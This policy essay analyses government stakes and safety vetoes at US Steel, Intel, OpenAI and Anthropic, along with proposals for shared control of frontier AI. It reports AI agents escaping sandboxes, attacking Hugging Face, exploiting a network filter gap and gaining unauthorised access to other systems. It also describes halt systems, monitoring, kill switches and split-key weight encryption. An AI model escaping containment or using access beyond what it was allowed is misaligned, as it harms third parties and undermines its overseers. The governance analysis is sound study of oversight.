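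The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments (Spotlight PA, 2025). A White House official said that future presidents could hold the veto too, but the charter does not mention them (Newsio, 2025). The founders of a hybrid body could avoid this confusion by giving a veto to an office instead of a person.

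*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, the commerce under secretary for international trade. Trump also put David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, on the board. Both men lose these roles if they leave the government, and Trump can replace them at any time.

### The call about Granite City

In early September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November. The plant had not made steel since 2023, when the company idled the plant's last working blast furnace. It still rolled slabs from elsewhere into sheet steel, and US Steel wanted to concentrate that work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. The company promised not to lay off the workers or cut their pay.

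Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said Trump would use the golden share to prevent this (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). Lutnick later called the plan to pay workers at an idle plant "nonsense". On 19 September, US Steel announced it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City indefinitely.

Trump never formally used the veto, so nobody had to decide whether the plan counted as closing the plant. The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat" of the golden share, according to AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025). The steelworkers' union accused US Steel of trying to get out of its commitments, and the company replied that it was complying fully with the agreement. A rule requiring written reasons for each veto would not have covered a threat made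 by telephone. A hybrid body could also require members to report any threat to use a veto.

The intervention's connection to national security seems weak. Granite City makes sheet steel for construction, containers, pipes and cars, and US Steel planned to move the work to other American plants. The agreement protects Granite City only until 2027 but protects the company's other plants until 2035, so the negotiators do not seem to have thought Granite City essential.

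On the public evidence, the White House was mainly protecting jobs. The best argument against this reading is that an idle plant loses its workers and may be hard to reopen in a war. The site was still useful, since U. S. Steel restarted one of the blast furnaces in March 2026 and hired about 400 people to support it. But the company attributed the restart to customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2026).

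Trump's letter to US Steel comes close to defining every plant closure as a security matter. It begins by declaring that "American national security depends on the continued operation" of the company and its plants. The charter lets the government veto listed business decisions, such as closing a plant or changing the company's name, without showing that the decision endangers security. The veto was therefore wider than its stated purpose before anyone used it. Urenco's governments kept to a narrower list, though it too covered some commercial decisions.

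The golden share has since affected wage bargaining. When US Steel and the union negotiated a new contract in 2026, the union already had some of the protection against moving jobs overseas that it would normally have had to bargain for. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law, in an article republished by Portside, that this could put pressure on Cleveland-Cliffs, a competitor with no golden share, to offer similar terms. But they thought US Steel might be more reluctant to raise wages if it could not freely change its investments. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share put Trump in a difficult position, presumably because voters could now blame him for what the company did.

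An AI company should not copy US Steel's list, because most of it restricts the company's ability to stop or shrink something. An AI version would require the President's consent to withdraw a model or shut down a data centre, which could make missed stops more common. A golden share meant for safety should cover go decisions, such as sharing weights, and let the company halt its own models without asking anyone.

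### A shareholder that votes with the board

Intel's deal began with grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that supports American chipmaking. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay $5.7 billion of these grants early and another $3.2 billion under the Secure Enclave programme, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 22 August. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433 million shares at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price.

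The government has no right to a board seat or to inside information. Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025) also restricts how it votes. The department must attend shareholder meetings, so that its shares count towards the quorum, and must support everything the board recommends and oppose everything else. It may vote freely only on proposals that would:

- break the agreement, or make it much harder for Intel to keep it
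- end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with any part of the federal government

It also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

The government's "passive" 10% stake in Intel strengthens the board. If every share is voted and the government always votes with the board, opponents need about 56% of the remaining votes (50 of the other 90 percentage points) to tie. Under the same terms at an AI company, the government would have to vote against a shareholder proposal for independent safety tests if the board opposed it, because none of the exceptions covers public safety. But if shareholders tried to stop the company from working for the military, the government could probably vote as it liked.

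The deal also reduced the government's contractual control over Intel. An amendment described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 27 August removed most of the conditions on the original grants, including construction milestones, a share of profits above certain levels, workforce policies and regular reports. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries. Exchanging reports for shares without information rights seems a poor trade for a government that wants to know what a company is doing.

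Under the Intel deal, the government may buy another 241 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, because cheap new shares would dilute the existing ones, but Intel does not have to ask permission. An AI company could accept a similar penalty for breaking a safety commitment. This would work best for commitments that outsiders can easily check, such as paying for promised safety tests.

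The deal's legal basis is uncertain. Some Intel shareholders have sued the company's board and the government, arguing that officials had no right to demand shares in exchange for the grants. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former assistant defence secretary, welcomes the lawsuit in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She notes that Congress has explicitly allowed only a few agencies to take shares in companies.

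### Stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that he was still promoting the idea later that month as a way to make the American people rich.

In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to share the gains from AI, and in early July news outlets reported that it had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Trump also said he had discussed "partnerships" with Anthropic, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake. Both accounts could be true if the partnership discussions did not cover a stake.

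By early December 2026, neither the government nor any of the three companies had announced a deal. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the idea, says in its analysis *AI* that a gift of shares from OpenAI would probably require Congress to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to spend the proceeds.

Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which kinds of public ownership would share out AI's gains and which would strengthen public oversight. A stake without votes can only share out the gains. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, but it would not give officials any say over model releases. It would also be poor insurance against a disaster, because the shares would lose value just when the public needed compensation.

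Adding ordinary votes would have a limited effect, because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but do not normally vote on whether to release a model or restart one after a halt. Even in an election for directors, a 5% holder could change the result only if the other shareholders were almost evenly divided. A government that wants influence over safety needs reserved matters, a board seat or a law, and it can have any of these without owning ordinary shares.

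### Owner and regulator

In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raised the problem of regulatory conflicts. A government that owns part of a company it regulates has a financial reason to be lenient. If an order to halt a model reduced the developer's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, and one with the 50% stake that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed would lose $50 billion.

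The federal government could easily afford to lose $5 billion, so the political pressure might matter more than the financial loss. A president who had promised that the shares would make people rich would find it awkward to order a halt that made the price fall. The conflict would be worse if the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, because it could then profit from delaying Anthropic's model.

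Equal stakes in every leading company would remove that favouritism but could weaken competition. American Action Forum warns that officials on several boards would all represent the same owner, and might manage the whole industry instead of helping each company compete. For a similar reason, American law bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies. People who worry that competition makes AI companies careless might welcome some coordination, but a government with a stake in every company would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the industry's profits.

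Regulators can also use their powers to obtain shares. US Steel's golden share was a condition of approving the takeover. An AI company waiting for officials to approve a release might find a request for shares equally hard to refuse, even if the officials never linked the request to the approval.

Separating the owner from the regulator would help. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. If Congress accepts shares in AI companies, it should probably give them to an independent fund that has no part in testing models or deciding whether to release them.

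### The objections and the replies

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that even a small public stake lets politicians override business decisions. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the government's stake in Deutsche Telekom, which gave the company less reason to replace its copper network. After production of the Airbus A380 fell more than two years behind schedule, the French and German leaders negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. In 2015 France temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20% to defeat the board in a shareholder vote.

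R Street chose these examples to make its case, so they do not show that public stakes usually fail. It concedes that Airbus built competitive aircraft and challenged Boeing. France used ordinary shares against Renault, not a golden share. An agreement like Intel's would only partly prevent a government from doing the same, because the voting restrictions cover the shares issued under the deal but not shares the government later buys on the market.

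R Street argues more convincingly that AI models influence what people believe. A president with a veto over a steelmaker can keep a plant open, but one with a similar veto over an AI company might press it to change how its models answer political questions. This worry is more reasonable because officials needed only a telephone call in the Granite City case. A golden share in an AI company should therefore give no veto over decisions about a model's political content, though private threats would still be hard to detect.

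The American Action Forum expects public stakes to slow innovation and encourage favouritism. Companies might choose an AI product to please the White House, and AI companies with a public shareholder might get more government contracts. Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to extra restrictions abroad, where it earned 76% of its 2024 revenue. An AI company that sells to foreign governments would have at least as much reason to worry.

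Supporters of public stakes mostly accept that the current deals have problems. Taylor-Kale thinks the deals risk favouritism and waste, but argues that private investors can neglect industries that matter for defence. For example, the United States was the main producer of rare earth magnets in the 1990s and now depends on China for them. She wants Congress to define when the government may take shares and to ban conflicts of interest. *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some Democrats are considering their own version of the policy, while others question how Trump negotiated the deals and which companies benefit.

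Taylor-Kale's argument is stronger for magnets than for frontier AI, which does not lack private investors. The better argument for a public stake in AI is that taxpayers would share in the profits of a technology that may put some of them out of work. A tax could also do this without making the government a part-owner, though its revenue would still depend on the companies' profits.

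## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety vetoes inside AI companies

Owning ordinary shares in an AI company would not let a government stop the release of a model, but a few people inside the companies can stop one. OpenAI has a committee that can halt releases, and an outside trust elects most of Anthropic's board. These are not hybrid bodies, because neither arrangement gives a public official a vote. Both companies still had to decide who can block a profitable product and who can remove the people who block it.

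### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole company. Investors, including Microsoft, had no votes on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they thought he had not been candid with them. They could legally do this without anyone else's consent.

More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

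The dispute was about Altman's honesty with the board, not about whether a particular model was safe. But it showed that the directors could not use their formal power if the staff were willing to work elsewhere. Many employees also had a financial stake that might have become worthless if the company had collapsed. The directors weakened their position by explaining very little. A committee that delays one model asks less of the staff, so its decision is more likely to last, especially if it gives its reasons.

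Altman's removal and return led OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### What the committee may halt

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it, and the other members that September were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, as Peters reported for The Verge. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. At that stage the committee and the full board shared the authority to delay releases.

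OpenAI then proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the company's value, according to CalMatters, and a special class of shares that lets it appoint every director.

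The committee stayed with the nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed the company's own risk tests. The nonprofit's board selects the committee's members from among its directors. Because the nonprofit has no shareholders, the directors also choose their own successors.

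On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. Fannie Mae's public directors were never free to disregard shareholders' profits.

The agreement describes the committee's power in two ways that could lead to different results. One clause provides for "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which suggests that a release needs the committee's agreement. Another lets the committee order a halt, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. If four members split two to two, the first rule would block the release and the second would allow it. Neither the contract that sets out the approval right nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is public.

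Requiring fewer votes for a halt means the committee misses fewer unsafe models but halts more safe ones. Suppose the committee has five members with the same error rates as in the earlier seven-member example. If a halt needs three votes, the committee misses 16% of unsafe models and halts 6% of safe ones. If any two members can order a halt, it misses 3% and halts 26%.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the agreement mentions halting only in connection with releases. OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 happened while it was training and testing unreleased models.

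### What the attorneys general learn

Neither attorney general has a vote or a veto over a model. The California agreement requires OpenAI to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and to send the attorney general the approval contract. It must also give at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
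- a material reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights
- moving either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the state will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

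The California agreement does not require notice when the committee halts a release or when management overrules a safety concern. California officials may hear about such decisions at their regular meetings with OpenAI, for which senior managers must be available every quarter. The agreement also does not clearly require notice if the nonprofit's board replaces the committee's members, as long as the committee keeps its powers. Delaware might count replacing several members as a significant change.

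### Christiano's reasons for joining

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who helped develop the method of training AI models with human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, figures he described as subjective.

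Christiano worries that AI could soon take over AI research. Each improvement would then produce better AI researchers, and progress might become very fast. He also worries that companies train AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to get as much reward as possible, because this could lead an agent to seek power or hide what it has done.

He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also thinks outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify, which is difficult while the committee's decisions are mostly secret.

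### Who made the decisions in 2026

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that other requests for information had delayed models too, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign. But the testimony doesn't show what would happen if management refused.

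The committee's part in later decisions is less clear. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the pause without mentioning the committee.

The second pause began after an agent escaped on 20 September. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in a network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI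 staff member, announced on X that the models remained stopped. The pause ended on 1 October.

Management almost certainly stopped the first run and probably ordered the wider pause. OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further for weaknesses. Neither condition required the committee's approval.

Management probably also decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The committee may have reviewed or encouraged the decision, but a manager explained it publicly and cited the company's own standards.

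OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it now requires a review before staff can use a new model and before the public can. Under its older *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of staff assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. A board committee oversees them. If the new reviews work the same way, the leaders make the decision and the committee can intervene.

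The committee can veto a release, but managers seem to make most decisions to stop one. This is partly reassuring, because managers can halt a model without waiting for a committee of part-time directors. But outsiders have therefore seen little of what the committee does when managers want to continue.

### Thirty-five seconds

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how it works. Monitoring software examines a model's reasoning and actions, and can alert staff or pause the job on its own. To stop a job, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because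 the system briefly stores recent permissions.

No committee can meet as quickly as AI agents can act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain. If they spread these evenly over 48 hours, they took about 350 an hour, or about 2,100 in the six hours that NASA and Thiokol needed to settle their dispute over Challenger.

Requiring a meeting before a halt would waste most of the system's speed. A hybrid body could decide in advance what should trigger a halt and whether monitoring software may order one, then meet after a halt to vote on restarting.

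Noticing a problem and deciding to act can take much longer than the halt itself. In the procedure it described in August, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At that pace, the 35-second halt would be about 1% of the total delay.

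In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody gave the order to stop it, so a faster switch would not have helped. OpenAI also admitted that some of its monitoring had not covered the tests involved.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This rule prevents a model from escaping a halt by disabling Control Room, but also lets anyone who can disable the system stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. A hybrid body would need to control access to such a system and record every halt and restart. It would also need a separate way to stop models already in public use, because OpenAI handles those through different systems.

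### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic instead gave outsiders power over who sits on its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust, announced in 2023, as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust can choose and remove some of the directors, and its share has grown to a majority of the board's seven seats.

When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it kept the trust and added a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce this vote.

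The founders therefore decide every question that their share covers and that needs only a simple majority. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so three people could keep a majority of the votes indefinitely. If those three decided among themselves by majority, two of them could determine how those votes were cast.

The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. The filing still allows amendments. If an amendment needed 75% of all votes and the founders' share counted, the founders could block it alone but would need about half of everyone else's votes to pass it. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of those votes.

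### Who could remove the people who stopped a release

| Who could stop a release | How | Who could remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | By giving an order | The company's board |
| OpenAI's company board | By a vote | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI's safety committee | By requiring a halt | The nonprofit's board, by changing its members or powers |
| Anthropic's chief executive | By giving an order | The company's board |
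| Anthropic's board | By a vote | The trust for the majority it elects, shareholders for the rest |
| Anthropic's trust | Only by choosing directors who will do it | An amendment could take away its power |

The attorneys general do not appear in the table, because they could only ask a court to enforce OpenAI's promises.

OpenAI's committee can act more directly than Anthropic's trust. If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees would have to persuade the directors. If that failed, the trustees could replace enough directors to form a new majority, which could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The company might release the model before the trustees had finished.

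The trust is better at protecting directors who have already halted a release. Public shareholders may dislike a delay that costs Anthropic billions of dollars, but they cannot vote out the directors whom the trust elected. At OpenAI, most of the people who oversee the committee also sit on the company's board. If they disagreed with a halt as company directors, they could meet as the nonprofit's board and replace the committee's members. Their duty to consider only the mission should discourage this, though they could argue that releasing the model served the mission.

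### Doubts about independence

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony about two delays is some evidence against this, but the delays are hard to judge without knowing which models they affected or how long they lasted.

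Not For Private Gain raises more specific concerns. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The two newest directors ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The critics found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, so its part-time members probably depended on the company for information, as Freddie Mac's directors did.

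OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment may have met this requirement, since his statement mentions only that board. His appointment does not give the committee its own investigators. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but the critics doubted that the committee had enough resources. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

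*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, argued before the 2026 filing that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. The post also complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

When Anthropic appointed the economist Ben Bernanke as a trustee, it defended the trustees' independence by pointing out that they hold no equity and do not share in the profits. This protects well against greed but does not address the critics' point about amendments. The founders' shareholding partly addresses that point, because outside investors probably could not abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. But the trust's survival would then depend partly on the founders, one of whom is the chief executive it is supposed to be able to dismiss.

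Anthropic also argues that it has less need to stop. In August it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident more serious.

Nobody has publicly tested what would happen if the trust and the founders disagreed about a release. The trust could replace most of the board, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive. If most of the staff then threatened to follow him to another company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, the trustees might have to give way too. A hybrid body could give its safety members fixed terms to protect them from dismissal, but it would still need enough staff support to keep the project running after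 an unpopular halt.

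## Proposed voting rules for shared control of AI

Public officials have no vote on releases at OpenAI or Anthropic. Three proposals, none of which any government has adopted, would give governments much more power over frontier AI. Forethought, a research group, wants allied countries to jointly own a single AI project. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an American public fund to own half of every large AI company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AI companies privately owned but let their home government block dangerous models.

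### A 52% share for the United States

The philosopher William MacAskill describes an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. The founders would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without the project's approval.

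The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares.

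Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Forethought accepts this because it thinks the United States would not join on worse terms. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, sharing its weights or choosing its values, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The two-thirds vote might not restrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23%, only the other 77% of ownership would carry votes, and the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of those votes, just over two-thirds. Forethought does not make this calculation, which assumes that the threshold counts only voting shares and that the countries in good standing can vote their 10%.

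| Who holds the 23% | Points that carry votes | American share of votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 52% | No |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 59% | No |
| Companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies, and the 10% carries no votes | 67 | 78% | Yes |

The third case leaves little margin, because companies must hold at least 22 of the 23 points. But the United States might also start in that position, since the project would sell these shares in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes. If the threshold counted all shares instead, the United States would always need another 14.7 points from other countries.

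Whenever the United States has two thirds of the votes, only the need for the founders' consent restrains it. Any four of the other eight founders could then block a major decision. As measured by the Banzhaf index, the consent rule would cut the American share of power over major decisions from 100% to about 25% and give each of the other founders about 9%.

The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, so the United States might be able to rewrite the rules by itself. This is probably an oversight, because one of the plan's main aims is stopping any single country from controlling superintelligence. But the treaty is the part that governments would sign, so negotiators should restore the consent requirement and apply it to amendments too.

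Neither version lists halting or restarting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could do either alone, while the other founders could not win a vote to halt a run. The treaty calls for a "responsible scaling policy" that could set conditions for a halt. The policy must be approved by two thirds of the votes, which the United States might also have.

Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2% and have no seat, although its consent would count as much as Germany's.

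Forethought explains why the weights are fixed in *AGI and World Government* (2026). If votes were based on population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating millions of digital citizens. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought concedes that fixed weights could also become very unfair over time.

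The arrangement is meant to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But the draft has no default rule if talks on those terms fail, and Comsat benefited from this kind of delay.

MacAskill calls his plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and does not intend to pursue the research further. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power in one project, but tentatively prefers the plan to the alternatives.

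### Vetoes enforced by machinery

Forethought proposes giving the founders two powers that do not depend on winning a vote, though the draft treaty omits these too. The project would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that decrypting the model would require six of the nine to agree. The founders' leaders would also have access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

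Forethought does not specify how to split the weights, but a cryptographic method from 1979 would work. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret key, treat the key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and give each founder a different point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it, so any six founders could recover the key together. Five points are equally consistent with every possible key, so five founders would learn nothing about it.

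This gives the founders a veto over a decision to proceed, because the model stays locked unless enough of them cooperate. The veto would be much harder to ignore than the rule in US Steel's charter that makes a forbidden act "null and void". But if four founders lost their parts or refused to use them, the project could not decrypt its own stored model.

The split protects only stored copies. A model has to be decrypted to run, so officials who seized a data centre might be able to copy the weights from its memory, unless the chips were designed to prevent this. Forethought proposes the split only "if technically feasible". In an online discussion of its earlier Intelsat paper, Forethought suggested that, instead of sharing all the technical information as the original Intelsat did, the body could give members encrypted pieces of the weights.

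A kill switch is a veto that stops something already running. Forethought does not say whether one founder could use it alone. If one founder could, a single vote would be enough to trigger a stop. If each of the nine founders had an independent 2% chance of misusing its switch in a given year, at least one would do so in about one year out of six (1 − 0.98⁹).

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a scheme in which each of *M* countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres. The data centres run only while at least *N* messages arrive, so countries can force a halt by withholding theirs. If a halt should require *k* countries, *N* must be *M* − *k* + 1. For example, if a halt requires six of nine countries, the data centres need four messages to keep running.

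Under this system, a country's silence counts as a vote to stop, so the machines would halt if a war or cyberattack cut off enough of the messages. Halting may be the right default for a dangerous model but would be a poor one for a model that hospitals relied on.

Forethought wants to prevent the United States from taking over the project's data centres, and Bostrom wants to protect foreign investors if it tries to seize a company. Neither proposal is mainly about unsafe models. In both cases, the United States is the most likely target, but it would physically control many of the machines and might find a way to disable the switch. A mechanical veto also works without a judge, so nobody can overrule a country that uses it for blackmail.

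Members would still need good evidence before they used any of these powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the people managing the risks estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. It also recommends special internal audits, and plans for emergencies such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

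### Half of every AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate those businesses from AI within 90 days.

Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving a public fund half of the company. The company would issue as many new shares as already existed, so an investor with 10% would end up with 5%. If the company issued more shares later, the fund would receive a matching number. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a penalty based on a 60% stake, which could give the fund a majority.

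A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. The bill sets no fixed number of seats, but the commission would seek as many as the shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, that number would depend heavily on who else votes.

If every private shareholder votes against the fund's candidates and each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, every seat is tied. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect their successors, so the company's existing directors would remain. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. On a seven-member board, each side could then be sure of three seats, and the seventh would be tied.

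In practice, some private shareholders would not vote. If the owners of 80% of the private shares voted, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%, and could elect the whole board. The fund would also gain a majority if a company bought back a tenth of its private shares and the fund sold none, because its stake would rise to 52.6%.

Special shares complicate this. The bill gives the fund half of every class of shares, which prevents founders from keeping control through shares with extra votes. At OpenAI, the fund would presumably receive half of the special class that lets the nonprofit appoint directors, so the fund and the nonprofit would have to agree on every appointment. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Two shares cannot each carry 50.1%, and the bill does not explain how to divide the existing one.

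A board split evenly between public and private directors would need support from both sides to approve a budget or appoint a chief executive. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the fund's seats would let it block decisions that harm Americans. Polcz helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*.

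As at Urenco, the power to block a proposal does not include the power to order a halt. If managers had already decided to release a model, the four public directors could not stop them without support from any of the four private ones. But Sanders said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. To guarantee that ability, the bill would need to let the public directors order a halt by themselves or require board approval for every release.

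### Seven commissioners

The President would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, which would still allow one party to hold a majority. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or work for one in the five years after leaving the commission.

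The bill sets no quorum and has no rule for breaking ties. A vote could tie if one of the seven members resigned or abstained. The President would have 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list from congressional leaders, but the leaders would have no deadline for submitting one. So they could leave seats empty, as the Bush administration did at Fannie Mae.

The bill also fixes a problem seen at Fannie Mae, whose public directors owed their loyalty to shareholders. The fund's representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profits. But the bill does not rank the goals, so a director could cite public safety to defend a halt or solvency to defend an early restart.

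Another clause forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies. This addresses the worry that a single public owner would weaken competition, but it might also prevent the commission from making every company delay the same kind of dangerous model.

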